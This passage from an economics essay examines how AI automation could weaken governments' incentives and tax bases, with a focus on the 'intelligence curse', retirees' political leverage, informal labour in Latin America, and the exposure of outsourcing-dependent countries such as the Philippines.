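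Taxes and funds protect people only if governments choose to use them that way. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken governments' reasons to do so. Modern governments depend on workers for tax revenue and firms depend on them for labour, so both gain from educated, healthy people. Workers can also press their demands by striking. If AI did the work and its owners paid the taxes, governments would lose little by neglecting everyone else.

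They compare this to the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to have corrupt, undemocratic governments. A ruler who can live on oil revenue has less need for productive citizens. Autor and Kausik raise the same worry about a falling labour share if workers own little capital, and point out that monarchs or small groups of insiders often control mineral-rich economies.

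Their counterexample is Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, and whose voters could decide what to do with the money. Economists also dispute how often oil causes bad government. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic, which suggests that many oil states were undemocratic for older reasons. The analogy is therefore weaker for countries that are already firmly democratic. But oil states own their oil, whereas a government that relied on tax from a few AI companies would have reason to accommodate those companies, even if it still held elections.

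Retired people are the best evidence that voters can protect public support even when they don't work. Most no longer work or pay much payroll tax, yet Social Security is the largest programme in the US budget, and politicians who propose cuts usually face a backlash. Older Americans vote in large numbers, and most younger people expect to be old one day. But retired people also paid into the system while they worked, which gives them a claim that a graduate who never found a job would lack.

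The 2021 child payments had no such protection. They roughly halved child poverty, but Congress let them lapse after a year. Votes therefore matter, but they do not guarantee support for everyone who needs it. Public support for people displaced by AI might depend largely on whether they are a minority, as British handloom weavers were, or a majority of voters.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, is more hopeful, noting that earlier economic upheavals led governments to create the welfare state, modern income tax and value added tax, though sometimes belatedly. If the response to AI were also late, people who lost their jobs would have to get by until new policies arrived.

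### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Poorer countries have far less public money to replace wages. In 2023, taxes averaged 19% of GDP in middle-income countries and 13% in low-income ones. To raise another 10% of GDP, a typical low-income country would have to increase its tax revenue by about three-quarters.

These countries depend less on taxing wages, which gives their revenue some protection if wages fall. Taxes on goods and services bring in over half of their revenue on average. In Latin America, personal income tax raises 9.6% of tax revenue, compared with 23.7% in the OECD, according to Regfollower, a tax news service. But people who lose their wages spend less and so pay less sales tax, and many of them buy from street traders who collect none.

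More than two-thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras are *informal*, meaning that they have no legal protections at work and no social insurance to fall back on if they lose their wages. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, cite estimates that 26% to 38% of Latin American jobs are exposed to generative AI, but that only 2% to 5% are at serious risk of automation. Informal workers, such as street traders, are less exposed than office staff, so AI is less likely either to replace them or to make them more productive.

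AI could hurt informal workers by pushing people who lose formal jobs into competition with them. In a model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, formal firms import AI, and anyone who loses a formal job can work informally. If AI complements formal workers, cheaper AI creates formal jobs and raises wages. If it substitutes for them, displaced workers move into informal work. Unemployment may then hardly change, because few people without benefits can afford to be unemployed, but the displaced workers lose their insurance and the government loses their taxes. The model treats all households as one, so it cannot show how much poorer the displaced workers become.

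Countries that sell office services to richer ones face a more direct threat. The Philippines earns around 8% of its GDP from call centres and other outsourced office work, which employ about 1.9 million people. If an American bank replaces a Manila call centre with AI, the Philippines loses the wages, the taxes on them and the spending they supported. The savings go to the bank, its customers and an AI company, none of which the Philippines can tax.

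AI can also send money abroad when it replaces work done for local customers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines which taxes reach AI profits when foreigners own the software. Bastani and colleagues find that foreign ownership can turn a budget gain into a loss even in Europe. In their model, deficits grow if foreigners supply all the extra capital, even when governments hold public services at their old level. A poorer country could still tax the AI services that its own people and firms buy, but that would raise the price of a tool its businesses need.

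Help from abroad could achieve a lot, because a dollar buys much more in a poor country. A payment like Kenya's $22.50 a month to each of the roughly 800 million people living on less than $3 a day would cost about $216 billion a year. That is around 0.2% of world output and about as much as all official aid from rich countries in 2024. But the people who would need the money cannot vote in the countries where AI companies pay taxes.
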